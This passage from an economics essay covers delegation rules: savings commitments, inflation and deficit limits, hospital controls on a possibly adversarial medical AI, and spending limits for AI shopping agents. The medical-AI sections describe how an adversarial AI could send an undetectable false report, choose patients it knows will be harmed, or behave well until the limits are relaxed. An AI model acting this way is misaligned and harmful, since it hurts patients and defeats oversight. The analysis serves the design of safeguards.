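| One account with the best penalty | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| One free account and one locked until retirement | 2.5% | 6.1% |
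| Upper limit for any system | 2.9% | 6.1% |

A 40% penalty is too weak for a household with strong present bias (a β of 0.2) and needlessly harsh for one with none. The government wants to respond to need, but a large withdrawal may reflect only temptation. If β varies evenly and widely enough compared with need, there is a range in which households that want to spend more are no needier on average. The government then has no reason to let them spend more, so it caps them all at the same amount.

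The case for a hard floor therefore differs from the one Amador and colleagues made. They ruled out payments between households, so the earlier self could do little except set limits. Beshears and colleagues allow such payments and still find that a locked account is nearly optimal, because the government does not know how tempted each household is.

The most tempted households account for most of the gain. Moving from a free second account to a locked one benefits households with a β of 0.2 by about 30% of their wealth, while households with no present bias lose 0.23%. These figures depend on the government's judgement that present bias is a mistake and on how common severe present bias is. The even spread of β between 0.2 and 1 is an assumption, although its average of 0.6 is close to existing estimates.

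Adding a third account with a moderate penalty raises the gain by only 0.03% of wealth. The best penalty for that account is about 13%, close to the 10% that American savers pay on many early withdrawals from retirement accounts. In the simulation, households withdraw 90% of the money in this third account before they retire. Heavy withdrawals alone therefore do not show that a pension system is badly designed. But the simulated system puts 47% of each household's resources into the locked account, far more than Americans have to save.

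### Letting savers choose their own limits

*Optimal Illiquidity* assumes that households do not foresee their own present bias, so the government in its model cannot use their advance choices to screen them. In reality, some people do foresee it, and several banks have offered them ways to restrict themselves.

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a bank in the Philippines to test a savings account that blocked withdrawals until the client reached a date or an amount she had chosen. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of those offered the account, 202 (28%) accepted.

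The average savings balance in the group offered the account rose by 42% after six months and 82% after a year, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. But only about half of those who opened an account ever added to their first deposit, and the offer appears to have led about 10% of the group to save more. A later trial in the Philippines involved 10,000 randomized door-to-door offers of a commitment account. *Price and control elasticities of demand for savings* (Karlan and Zinman, 2018) reports that 23% of people accepted, and that the interest rate had no clear effect on how much they saved.

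Some people prefer severe restrictions. *Self Control and Commitment*, by Beshears, Choi and colleagues, describes an experiment in which each participant divided money between a free account and a commitment account whose withdrawal rules varied at random. When both accounts paid the same interest, the strictest commitment account attracted the most money. The published version, *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits* (2020), adds that the penalty mattered less when the commitment account paid more interest. This suggests that some participants had no present bias or did not know they had it. Higher penalties did not reduce deposits in any version of the experiment.

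The experimenters set those penalties, but John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, let savers set their own. She worked with a rural bank in the Philippines and 913 people from low-income areas. Everyone received a free savings account with 100 pesos in it and made a personal savings plan. She then offered a randomly chosen half of them an account that required regular deposits. If a client fell three or more deposits behind, the bank closed the account and charged a penalty that the client had chosen in advance, as John, then writing as Hofmann, explained in a World Bank blog post. Another quarter could open an account like the one in the earlier Philippine trial, and the rest received no further offer.

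| Group | Accepted the offer | Average bank savings compared with the group that got no offer | What happened to those who accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regular deposits | 27% | 429 pesos more | 55% defaulted and paid a penalty |
| Restricted withdrawals | 42% | 148 pesos more | 79% made no further deposit |

Clients who received no further offer saved an average of 27 pesos, so both offers had large average effects. But the penalties were between 150 and 300 pesos, about a day's wage, and more than half of the defaults came immediately after the account was opened. Those clients paid the penalty and saved almost nothing.

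John's explanation is that many clients underestimated their present bias and chose penalties that were too small. Suppose a deposit costs a client 100 when it is due and will be worth 120 to her later. Her β is 0.7, so when the deposit is due she will value the benefit at 84, and she will need a penalty of at least 16 to make her pay. She wants the smallest penalty that will work, because an emergency might force her to default.

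| What she believes β is | Penalty she chooses | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 16 | She makes the deposit |
| 0.8 | 4 | She defaults and loses 4 |
| 0.9 | None, because she expects to save anyway | She does not save, but pays nothing |

The client who partly understands her present bias does worst. John's data fit this explanation. For a given level of present bias, clients who seemed more aware of it were less likely to open the account. When they did open it, they chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

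Bad luck could also cause defaults, but it would not easily explain why most clients either stopped immediately or completed the whole plan. John could measure self-awareness only indirectly, through survey questions, but her results fit those of other studies. In one trial, 66% of the smokers who staked their savings on quitting failed a nicotine test after six months and lost an average of 277 pesos.

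Tanner's director could offer her manager a choice of limits because the manager knew his own bias. Savers may not know theirs, so a bank cannot assume that a client will choose the limit that suits her. A penalty that is too weak is worse than a floor that is too low. If the saver with $1,000 believes her β is 0.9 when it is 0.7, she sets a floor of $423 instead of $464. That floor still improves her choices when her need is high, because she can't avoid it by paying a penalty.

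### A ceiling on inflation

A central bank can stimulate the economy for a while by creating more inflation than people expect. Before firms and workers set prices and wages, society would like the bank to promise not to do this. Afterwards, the bank is tempted to do it even if it shares society's goals. People anticipate this, so on average inflation is higher but the economy gets no stimulus.

Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked how much freedom society should give a central bank that knows more than the public about the state of the economy. In their model, which covers many periods, the rule could depend on the bank's whole history, but they found that society needs only a ceiling on inflation.

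A simple calculation for a single period shows how the ceiling works. Let θ be the inflation rate that suits the state of the economy, equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 4%. People expect inflation of x, and the bank wants to surprise them by t percentage points. It chooses inflation π to minimize

(π − θ)² + (π − x − t)².

If the bank is free to choose, inflation is higher by t in every state than under the best rule society could write if it saw the state itself. The temptation therefore acts like the constant bias in the benchmark model. When t is 0.75, inflation averages 2.75% instead of 2%, and the average surprise is still zero. The best ceilings are:

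| Temptation t | Best ceiling | How often it binds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.31 | 2.75% | 25% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 50% |
| 1.31 | 2.25% | 75% |
| 2 or more | 2% | Always |

When t is 0.75, society's expected loss is 0.94 under the best ceiling, 1.23 if the bank is free, and 1.33 if inflation is always 2%. (These figures leave out t², which no rule can change.) Stronger temptation lowers the best ceiling until the bank has no discretion. Athey and colleagues found the same in their full model. But Waki, Dennis and Fujiwara (2014) report in slides that the bank does not permanently lose all its discretion in a New Keynesian model, in which inflation today depends on expected inflation tomorrow.

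Athey and colleagues assume that society knows how strong the temptation is and is unsure only about the state of the economy. In the one-period example, suppose society sets an inflation ceiling of 2.5% because it believes the temptation is 0.75, when it is actually 2. Once people have adjusted their expectations, inflation averages 2.48%. Society's expected loss is 1.51, which is higher than if it had fixed inflation at 2%.

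### Deficit limits that governments can break

A government that values its own spending more than citizens do has the same problem as the tempted saver. Amador and colleagues show that, under their condition on needs, the best fiscal constitution is just a cap on government spending.

Economic shocks often last for several years, so a government with a good reason to borrow this year is likely to have one next year too. Halac and Yared (2014) found that when shocks persist in this way, the best rule depends on what the government did in the past, so a fixed cap is not enough.

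Governments can also break their own rules. Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, assume that society can deter overspending only by threatening penalties, which have a maximum size and harm society as well as the government. They found that, under a condition on the distribution of shocks, the best rule is a deficit limit with the largest available penalty for any violation, however small.

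In the benchmark model, weak penalties require a looser limit. Suppose the action is the deficit and the government's bias is 0.2. In the highest state, the government wants a deficit of 1.2. Under the usual cap of 0.8, it would gain 0.16 by breaking the rule, so it complies only if the penalty is at least that large. If the largest possible penalty is 0.09, the tightest limit it will always obey is 0.9. Society's expected loss then rises from 0.029 to 0.031.

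Sometimes it is better to set a limit that the government will break in an emergency. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of a severe emergency, in which society wants a deficit of 2 and the government wants 2.2. A limit that the government would respect even then would have to be at least 1.9, which is too loose to restrain it in ordinary times, and society's expected loss would be about 0.040. With a limit of 0.9, the government breaks the limit in the emergency and both sides suffer the penalty, but society's expected loss is only about 0.032. The looser limit would be better if the chance of an emergency were above 7%.

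Halac and Yared found more generally that the best rule allows violations only if penalties are weak and the shocks that cause them are rare. A violation therefore does not necessarily mean that the limit was wrong.

When no outside body can penalize a government for breaking a deficit limit, the deterrent has to come from how later governments will behave. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2017) describe a punishment in which a violation leads to a period of overspending. During that period, governments face a *surplus limit*, which is in effect a minimum on borrowing, and fiscal discipline returns once a government respects it. The prospect of this harmful period deters governments from breaking the deficit limit.

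In these models, society knows how biased the government is. If society sets the limit at 0.9 because it believes the bias is 0.2, but the bias is really 0.3, the government also breaks the limit in the highest tenth of ordinary states. Society is then harmed by both the extra deficit and the penalty.

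## A medical AI that may be aligned or adversarial

A hospital is considering letting an AI system decide which patients receive a treatment that benefits some and harms the rest. The AI may be much better than the hospital at telling these patients apart, but the hospital does not know the AI's goal and cannot check its reasoning. The AI may pick the patients who will benefit, or it may use the same knowledge to pick the ones who will be harmed.

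*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) studies an AI that either maximizes or minimizes a hospital's payoff. To protect itself, the hospital can fix the share of each patient group that the AI treats, much as a firm can set acceptance rates for a hiring manager. It can also limit what the AI learns about the patients, whereas most principals in the earlier cases took the agent's information as given.

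### What the hospital knows and controls

The hospital gains 1 when it treats a patient who benefits, loses 1 when it treats one who does not, and gets 0 when it leaves a patient untreated. It sorts patients into groups, for example by age, and knows each group's *base rate*, the share of its patients who would benefit from treatment. Without the AI, the hospital does best to treat everyone in a group if the base rate is above 1/2 and nobody if it is below.

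The AI also receives further inputs, such as scans, genetic markers or clinical notes. The hospital does not know how these relate to the treatment's success, but Fudenberg and Liang assume that it can set a lower and an upper limit on the probability of success given a patient's inputs. If the lower limit is 1/3, at least a third of patients with the same inputs would benefit, so even an adversarial AI cannot find a set of patients who would nearly all be harmed. The hospital might keep the probability within these limits by withholding some inputs or reporting them in broad categories.

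For each combination of limits and treatment rates, the hospital considers two payoffs. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the inputs are as helpful to it as the limits allow. In the worst case, the AI is adversarial and the inputs are as helpful to it as the limits allow. The *Hurwicz criterion* combines the two payoffs as

η × worst case + (1 − η) × best case,

where η is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses the hospital's caution. At η = 1, this is the max-min criterion, and the hospital never uses the AI. The weight is not simply the probability that the AI is adversarial, because it also reflects the hospital's uncertainty about the inputs.

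### An example with a base rate of 4/9

In Fudenberg and Liang's main example, there is one group with a base rate of 4/9, and the weight on the worst case is 5/8. These are the payoffs per patient in the group:

| Permitted success probabilities | Share treated | Best case | Worst case | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any | 4/9 | 4/9 | −4/9 | −1/9 |
| Between 1/3 and 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/18 | 1/36 |
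| AI not used | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a treatment would help 400 of 900 patients and harm the other 500. If the hospital does not restrict the inputs and has the AI treat 400 patients, an aligned AI may pick exactly the 400 who would benefit, while an adversarial one may pick 400 who would be harmed. At a weight of 5/8, the hospital would rather treat nobody.

With a lower limit of 1/3, the hospital has the AI treat only 150 patients. At best, all 150 benefit. At worst, 50 benefit and 100 are harmed, for a net loss of 50. The restriction reduces the possible gain from 400 to 150, but it also reduces the possible loss from 400 to 50, and the hospital now does better with the AI than without it.

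### Why a treatment rate is not enough

When the inputs are unrestricted, the hospital can reduce the possible loss only by giving up an equal possible gain. If the base rate is below 1/2, the hospital would treat nobody without the AI, so each patient the AI treats could raise or lower the hospital's payoff by 1. If the base rate is above 1/2, the hospital would treat everyone without the AI, so each patient the AI leaves untreated could raise the payoff by 1, by avoiding harm, or lower it by 1, by missing a benefit.

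Lowering the treatment rate from 400 patients to 200 therefore halves both the gain and the loss. A hospital that puts a weight above 1/2 on the worst case should not use the AI, and one that puts a weight below 1/2 on it should set the treatment rate equal to the base rate.

The fixed treatment rate still matters, because without it an adversarial AI could treat all 500 patients who would be harmed. Fudenberg and Liang's 2025 version of *Friend or Foe* did not fix the rate. The AI reported how the inputs related to success, and the hospital then treated every patient whose reported chance was at least 1/2. Suppose 40% of patients would benefit, and an input separates them exactly from the 60% who would be harmed. An adversarial AI could report that the treatment would help two-thirds of the larger group and nobody in the smaller one. This report agrees with the known base rate, so the hospital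 cannot detect the lie. It treats the larger group, harming 60% of its patients. A fixed treatment rate of 40% would have limited the harm to 40%.

### Which information to withhold

For a group with a base rate p below 1/2, the hospital should raise the lower limit on the success probability but leave the upper limit at 1. This lets the AI identify patients who are certain to benefit, but makes it hard to identify patients who are certain to be harmed.

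An upper limit below 1 would make both cases worse. Suppose the hospital keeps the lower limit of 1/3 but adds an upper limit of 2/3. If it wants to use the AI as fully as possible, it should set the treatment rate at the largest share of patients who could have the highest permitted success probability,

(p − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit).

With 900 patients, that share rises from 150 patients to 300. At best, 200 benefit and 100 are harmed, and at worst, 100 benefit and 200 are harmed. The possible net gain falls from 150 to 100, and the possible net loss rises from 50 to 100. When an aligned AI can find patients who are sure to benefit, it does more good and the hospital can treat fewer patients, which gives an adversarial AI less scope for harm.

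Raising the lower limit has a cost, because it also makes it harder for an aligned AI to separate the patients. Fudenberg and Liang show that for intermediate weights the best lower limit is

1 − √((1 − p) / (2η)).

For the 900 patients, their formulas give:

| Weight on the worst case | Best lower limit | Patients treated | Best case | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0% | 400 | +400 | −400 |
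| 0.4 | 17% | 300 | +300 | −200 |
| 0.625 | 33% | 150 | +150 | −50 |
| 0.8 | 41% | 51 | +51 | −9 |
| 0.9 or more | AI not used | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restricting the inputs can help even a fairly optimistic hospital. At a weight of 0.4, the hospital would use the AI even without the restriction, for a weighted total of 80, but the restriction raises the total to 100. The restriction also raises the weight below which the AI is worth using from 0.5 to 0.9.

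In a group with a base rate above 1/2, the hospital should instead lower the upper limit. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients would benefit and the weight is again 5/8. The best upper limit is about 75%, and the AI should leave 65 patients untreated. If none of them would have benefited, the hospital gains 65 compared with treating everyone. In the worst case, about 48 of them would have benefited, and the hospital loses 32.

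### Which patients to hand over first

A cautious hospital should start with the groups whose base rate is closest to 1/2, where it knows least about whether a particular patient will benefit. Fudenberg and Liang illustrate this with three age groups. Their formulas give the weights at which the hospital should stop using the AI:

| Age group | Base rate | Distance from 1/2 | Stop using the AI at a weight of |
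| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–39 | 4/9 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| 40–75 | 7/10 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Over 75 | 1/10 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The lower limit cannot exceed the base rate, because the patients' success probabilities must average to the base rate. In the oldest group, even the tightest limit lets the AI pick patients of whom nine in ten would be harmed, for an average loss of 0.8 per patient treated. In the youngest group, the tightest limit reduces the average loss to 1/9 per patient treated.

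The cutoffs follow from this. As the lower limit approaches the base rate, the AI treats very few patients, but each still offers a gain of 1 at best, against an average loss of 1 − 2p at worst. The hospital benefits from treating at least a few of them if

(1 − η) × 1 > η × (1 − 2p),

which means that η must be below 1/(2 − 2p). For a base rate of 4/9, this is 0.9.

If harming a patient is worse than failing to help one, the hospital should treat a patient only if the chance of success is above a higher threshold. For example, if harm counts three times as much as benefit, the threshold is 3/4. The groups closest to the threshold generally come first, but Fudenberg and Liang adjust the distance for how far the success probability could move. For a base rate p below 1/2, the adjusted distance is (3/4 − p)/(1 − p), so the youngest group still comes before the oldest.

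### An AI that only advises

A hospital could instead have the AI advise a doctor, who makes the decision. *Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) studies an adviser that reports its true belief with a known probability α and may otherwise report anything. The doctor knows how well informed the adviser is and may have information of her own. She chooses the rule for responding to reports that maximizes her expected payoff, assuming that untruthful reports do as much damage as possible.

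Dworczak and Smolin show that she should have a *trust region*, a set of reports that she takes at face value. She replaces any report outside this set with the report on its boundary that would serve her best if the original report were true. She then combines the resulting report with her own information in the usual way. If the question has only two answers, such as whether a tumour is malignant, the trust region is a range of probabilities, and she replaces a more extreme report with the nearer end of the range.

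The range can be surprisingly narrow. Suppose the AI's true estimates that a patient is ill are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The doctor has no information of her own and chooses how intensively to treat, on a scale from 0 to 1. Her losses are quadratic, and the right intensity is 1 for an ill patient and 0 for a healthy one. A calculation in their model gives these ranges:

| Probability that the AI is truthful | Reports the doctor takes at face value |
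| --- | --- |
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

Suppose an AI is truthful 90% of the time and adversarial otherwise. When it is adversarial and estimates that a patient is probably healthy, it does the most damage by reporting a probability of illness above 76%. Reports in that range therefore mix truthful ones, which average 88%, with adversarial ones, where the AI's true estimate averages 25%. The average chance of illness across all these reports is 76%, so the doctor should treat each of them as a 76% chance. She can trust a report of 60%, because an adversarial AI would do more damage with an extreme report.

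This rule does not depend on a promise, unlike the lotteries for mergers and investments. If the doctor expects the adversarial AI to report in the most damaging way, the rule gives her best response to each report, so she has no reason to abandon it later.

With only two possible answers, the advice helps only if the AI is truthful more than half the time. Otherwise, an adversarial AI can reverse the truth often enough to make the reports worthless. With more possible answers, the advice may help even if the AI is truthful much less often. Suppose there are ten equally likely diseases and the AI always knows which one the patient has. If it tells the truth 20% of the time and otherwise names one of the nine wrong diseases at random, the disease it names has a 20% chance of being the right one, up from 10% without the report. Dworczak and Smolin prove that such an adviser is useful whenever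 it is truthful more than 10% of the time, provided that every piece of information would affect the doctor's best decision.

The trust region is less useful if the doctor can only treat or not treat and knows nothing beyond the base rate. Dworczak and Smolin find that, except in borderline cases, she should either follow all the advice or ignore it all. If the AI knows exactly who would benefit, a calculation shows that she should follow it if it is truthful more than 56% of the time in the youngest of the three age groups, 70% in the middle one and 90% in the oldest. The order of the groups is the same as in Fudenberg and Liang's model. But if the hospital also fixed the treatment rate at the base rate, 50% would be enough in every group.

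### If the base rates or the limits are wrong

A hospital with good records may know its base rates well, but those rates can change when it starts treating a different population. Suppose it expects 400 of the 900 patients to benefit when only 300 would. If the lower limit of 1/3 holds, every patient must have a success probability of exactly 1/3, so the AI cannot tell them apart. It still has to treat 150 patients, and the hospital can expect a net loss of 50 even if the AI is aligned.

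A cap would avoid this, because an aligned AI could treat fewer patients. In the original example, a cap would also protect the hospital as well as an exact rate, because an adversarial AI does the most damage there by treating as many patients as it can. In groups with a base rate above 1/2, a floor would do the same.

Limiting the inputs is harder than setting a treatment rate. The hospital needs to know something about how the inputs relate to success to be sure that no combination of them identifies patients whose chance of success is below 1/3. The AI may also find patterns in a scan that no doctor has noticed. If the limit fails completely, an adversarial AI could harm all 150 patients it treats, tripling the hospital's net loss. Fudenberg and Liang treat the limits as free choices and don't address which ones a hospital could achieve with real medical data.

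Adding noise can guarantee a lower limit on the probability of success without any knowledge of how the inputs relate to success, but it also imposes an upper limit. Suppose the hospital replaces each patient's record, with probability 3/4, with that of a random patient from the same group. With a base rate of 4/9, the success probability given any record is then between 1/3 and 7/12. If the AI treats 400 of the 900 patients, the best case falls from a gain of 400 to one of 67, while the worst case improves only from a loss of 400 to one of 133. The noise makes the AI's choices more random, and treating random patients in this group does more harm than good. To set a lower limit without an upper one, which would be better, the hospital has to know which inputs predict success and which predict harm.

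### An AI with a milder bias

Few people would expect a misaligned medical AI to choose the worst possible patients. Fudenberg and Liang note that an AI can be misaligned without being malicious, for example if its developers trained it on a measurable proxy for the real goal. Dworczak and Smolin say they assume the worst because the doctor cannot rule out any behaviour, even if she does not believe the AI is hostile. The assumption still greatly affects which rule is best.

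Suppose the AI ranks patients correctly and its only fault is that it would treat too many of them. Setting the treatment rate then removes the bias completely. With unrestricted inputs, the AI could find all 400 patients who would benefit. A hospital that restricted the inputs and treated only 150 would lose most of that benefit without gaining any protection.

Restricting the inputs is also a mistake if a misaligned AI would choose on grounds unrelated to the patients' benefit. Of the 400 patients it treated, about 178 would benefit and 222 would be harmed, for a net loss of 44 instead of 400. With the lower limit of 1/3 and 150 patients, the net loss would be about 17. In both cases, the possible gain is nine times the loss, so the hospital should use the AI if the probability of misalignment is below 90%. It should then leave the inputs unrestricted, because restricting them reduces the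 possible gain and loss in the same proportion.

A partly biased AI may be useful even if its goals differ considerably from the hospital's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) argues that trusting an AI with any problem requires nearly perfect alignment, but that on a particular problem, greater accuracy can outweigh a substantial difference in goals. For instance, an AI that slightly favours patients who are cheap to treat may still choose better than a doctor who cannot tell who will benefit.

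The hospital therefore needs the limits on inputs only if it takes seriously the possibility that the AI would choose worse than at random. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for future work, along with the possibility of learning about the AI from its results. In their example with 150 treated patients, 150 would benefit at best, about 67 if the AI chose at random and 50 at worst. If the hospital could observe these outcomes, it would learn a good deal about the AI from one round of treatment. But an adversarial AI that expected this could choose well at first and then harm patients after the hospital had relaxed the limits.

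## Spending caps and permissions for AI agents

A person who asks an AI agent to shop for her has to let it spend money. She is the principal, and she does not know whether the agent overspends, favours certain sellers or misses better offers. She can fix how much it spends, just as the hospital in the last case could fix how many patients its AI treated. Payment companies and AI developers have started to build such limits into their systems.

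### What the payment systems limit

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user authorises spending by signing a digital *mandate*. She approves the finalised purchase if she is present, or signs an *open* mandate listing the conditions a purchase must meet if she will be away. For example, she might tell the agent to buy a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100.

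AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits that she can include:

- a maximum, and optionally a minimum, for each payment
- a maximum for all payments together
- a list of merchants the agent may pay
- a list of cards or accounts it may use
- the earliest and latest payment dates
- how often it may pay, and how many times in all

The company that holds the user's payment details must check these limits before it releases a payment credential, and the card network may check them too. The merchant checks the items against a separate mandate. All of these checks must run in deterministic code, even if a company otherwise uses a language model to handle its side of the sale. The mandates protect the user only where both sides have adopted them. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a common standard for online checkouts, activates them only if the business and the shopping platform both support them.

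OpenAI and Stripe use a simpler permission. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a payment provider issues a single-use token limited to one merchant, one checkout, a maximum amount and an expiry time, and enforces those limits. Adyen, a competitor of Stripe, uses the same fields. OpenAI introduced the wider protocol alongside Instant Checkout, a feature for buying products inside ChatGPT. It has since dropped that feature, but merchants still use the protocol to show their catalogues, as Punto Informatico's *OpenAI cambia l'esperienza di acquisto in ChatGPT* reports.

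In November 2026, OpenAI began rolling out ChatGPT Wallet to some US subscribers. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, total and card, then approves it with a fingerprint or face scan, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026). The card network then issues a substitute card number for the payment. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* reports that OpenAI expects to let users approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, product category and time, but these limits are not yet available.

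| System | What it limits | Who sets the limits | Who enforces them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AP2 with an open mandate | Amounts, total, merchants, dates, number of payments | The user, in advance | The holder of the payment details, and sometimes the card network |
| OpenAI and Stripe token | One payment to one merchant, with a maximum and an expiry time | The agent or its operator, to match the purchase | The payment provider |
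| ChatGPT Wallet | Each purchase separately | The user, at checkout | The user, by approving or refusing |

### Which of these are delegation rules

An open mandate is a delegation set. The user commits to it before the agent finds an offer, and the agent may then make any purchase that meets its conditions. If the mandate sets a minimum and a maximum for each payment, it is a form of interval delegation. The minimum is weaker than the floors in earlier cases because it applies only to payments the agent makes, so an agent that buys nothing does not violate it.

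The token from OpenAI and Stripe also has a cap, but it does little to restrict the agent. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the agent sets the maximum to the transaction total. If it picks a $300 coat when a $200 one would do, the cap is $300. The token mainly restricts the merchant, which cannot charge more than the agreed price or use the token for another sale. In ChatGPT, OpenAI bases the maximum on what the user selected, according to OpenAI's *Key concepts*. The user's protection against a poor choice comes from that selection.

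Like the competition authority, a ChatGPT Wallet user does not see the options that the agent passed over. Asking for several options might help her too, but the authority had to promise to sometimes choose a worse project over a better one, and a shopper has little reason to keep such a promise.

### A $500 limit over ten purchases

Suppose a user lets an agent make ten purchases and spend at most $500 in total. If she had seen every offer, she would have spent $40 on each of five items and $60 on each of the other five. Her loss is the sum of the squared differences between what the agent spends on each item and what she would have spent. The agent's loss is calculated the same way, using the amounts it prefers instead of hers.

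Whatever the agent wants, she cannot lose more than $500 through these payments. This guarantee needs no knowledge of the agent's bias, but it does not ensure that the agent spends the money well. The next table shows what four agents would spend on each of the cheaper and each of the dearer items:

| Agent | No limit | At most $500 | Exactly $500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unbiased | $40 and $60 | $40 and $60 | $40 and $60 |
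| Wants to spend $20 more on every item | $60 and $80 | $40 and $60 | $40 and $60 |
| Wants to spend $20 less on every item | $20 and $40 | $20 and $40 | $40 and $60 |
| Wants to spend $20 more on the cheaper items only | $60 and $60 | $50 and $50 | $50 and $50 |

The second agent has to cut $200, and it takes $20 off each item, which removes its bias exactly, just as the school's fixed class average removed a teacher's constant generosity. The fourth agent has a reason to favour the cheaper items, perhaps because they all come from one seller. It cuts $10 from every item, so the favoured seller still gets $50 too much and the others get $50 too little.

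More generally, let bᵢ be the agent's bias on purchase i and b̄ its average bias. If the total limit binds, the user's loss is

Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² + (limit − total she would have spent)²/10.

The limit removes the average bias but leaves all the variation around it. The last term is the cost of setting the wrong total.

A required total can correct an agent that spends too little, but a ceiling can't. The third agent wants to spend only $300, so a $500 ceiling has no effect, while requiring it to spend exactly $500 would correct the underspending. But if the user would have wanted to spend only $400, the same requirement would make even an unbiased agent waste $100. AP2's budget is a ceiling, so a payment passes if it does not take the running total above the maximum. This suits a user who is confident that her agent will not spend too little.

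The agent also has to plan ahead. Suppose cheaper and more expensive items alternate, and the second agent spends what it likes until the money runs out. It spends $60, $80, $60 and so on, leaving $20 for the eighth item and nothing for the last two. A cap of $50 on each purchase would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from spending $60 when that was the right amount. AP2 lets the user combine the two kinds of limit, for example by capping each payment at $80 and the total at $500.

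A limit on the number of payments works like Harvard's limit on A grades. If an agent orders household supplies too readily, a maximum of twelve orders a year forces it to choose when to order. The limit corrects the agent's tendency to over-order if the agent and the user agree on which orders matter most. If orders under the mandate must also be a month apart, the agent cannot skip an order in a quiet month to place an extra one in a busy month.

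### When the limit is on the wrong thing

An agent can favour a seller without overspending. Suppose two sellers charge $50 for similar products, and the agent always buys from its favourite even though that seller's product is worse. Every payment is within the limit, but the user gets a worse product each time. If the favouritism affects how much the agent spends and the user knows which seller it favours, she can set a separate ceiling for that seller. In the ten-purchase example, ceilings of $200 for the favoured seller and $300 for the others would correct the fourth agent. But a ceiling cannot correct the choice between two $50 products, and a list of allowed merchants helps only if it excludes the favoured seller.

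The harm from a purchase may also depend little on its price. A cheap medicine can be harmful if it is the wrong one, and if the agent books the wrong train, the user may miss a flight, which can cost far more than the train ticket. With ChatGPT Wallet, the agent automatically gives the merchant the user's shipping address and contact details, according to The Indian Express article *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. A $5 order therefore gives a dishonest seller the same details as a $500 order. If each purchase carries a similar risk, limiting the number of purchases or allowing only a short list of approved merchants protects the user better than limiting spending.

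Separate limits can add up to more than the user intended. Dakota, a payments company, gives each payee its own budget by default, so an agent with five payees at $500 each can spend $2,500. Adding a sixth at $500 would raise the total to $3,000 without changing any amount the user had approved. Dakota therefore requires an overall limit on either the total amount or the number of payments in a period before a user can add a payee.

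A firm that runs many agents has the same problem, and it is worse if the agents are copies of one model. Suppose 100 agents each have a $500 spending limit and a 1% chance of wasting all of it. The expected total loss is $500. If the agents fail independently, the chance of losing more than $2,500 is about 0.05%. If they share a flaw that makes them all fail together or not at all, the firm has a 1% chance of losing $50,000.

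A shared limit would cap the firm's total loss and could also improve the agents' choices. As in the grading case, a fixed total works better the more decisions it covers. If ten agents make two purchases each and all have the same constant bias, one common total would achieve 95% of the possible gain from delegation, compared with 50% for ten separate totals. But someone has to divide the money among the agents, because otherwise the first ones to buy could use it all.

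### Can a user predict her agent's bias?

A user who knew the direction and size of her agent's bias could set tighter and better-aimed limits. Experiments have found strong biases in shopping agents, but many of these biases vary from model to model.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had AI models choose one of eight products, shown in two rows of four. They used Amazon listings from eight categories, such as toothpaste and washing machines. For each category they created 500 scenarios, shuffling the positions at random and varying the prices, ratings, review counts and promotional tags. Because these changes were random, they could estimate how each one affected the models' choices.

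All three models in the main experiment preferred the top row, but they preferred different columns. If the eight products were identical, the estimates imply these chances of selection, against 12.5% for an agent that ignored position:

| Model | Top-left position | Most favoured position | Least favoured position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 27% (top row, second column) | 3% (bottom row, first column) |
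| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 37% (top row, first column) | 4% (bottom row, third column) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 20% (top row, third column) | 6% (bottom row, second column) |

The models favored different product positions, so a user who had learned one model's preference would have misjudged another's. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash also switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Neither telling the models to ignore position nor giving them the products as a plain data list instead of a webpage significantly reduced this bias.

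Some mistakes by AI shopping agents cost little money. When one of several identical products was 1% cheaper, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time, which raised the average price by only about 0.6%. A spending limit would have to be extremely precise to prevent this error. The newest models almost always obeyed an explicit budget, colour or brand. Allouah and colleagues found much larger differences in which product the models chose when the user had stated no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models did so about 25% of the time.

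The order in which offers arrive can matter even more than their position on a page. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents bought for consumers and others sold for businesses. All the models tested strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which gave a fast response 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer. A user can therefore predict that her agent will favour the first offer, but she can't predict which seller will benefit unless she knows who will reply first. She could remove that seller's advantage by having the agent wait for all the offers and then see them in random order. Like the hospital's limit, this would restrict the agent's inputs.

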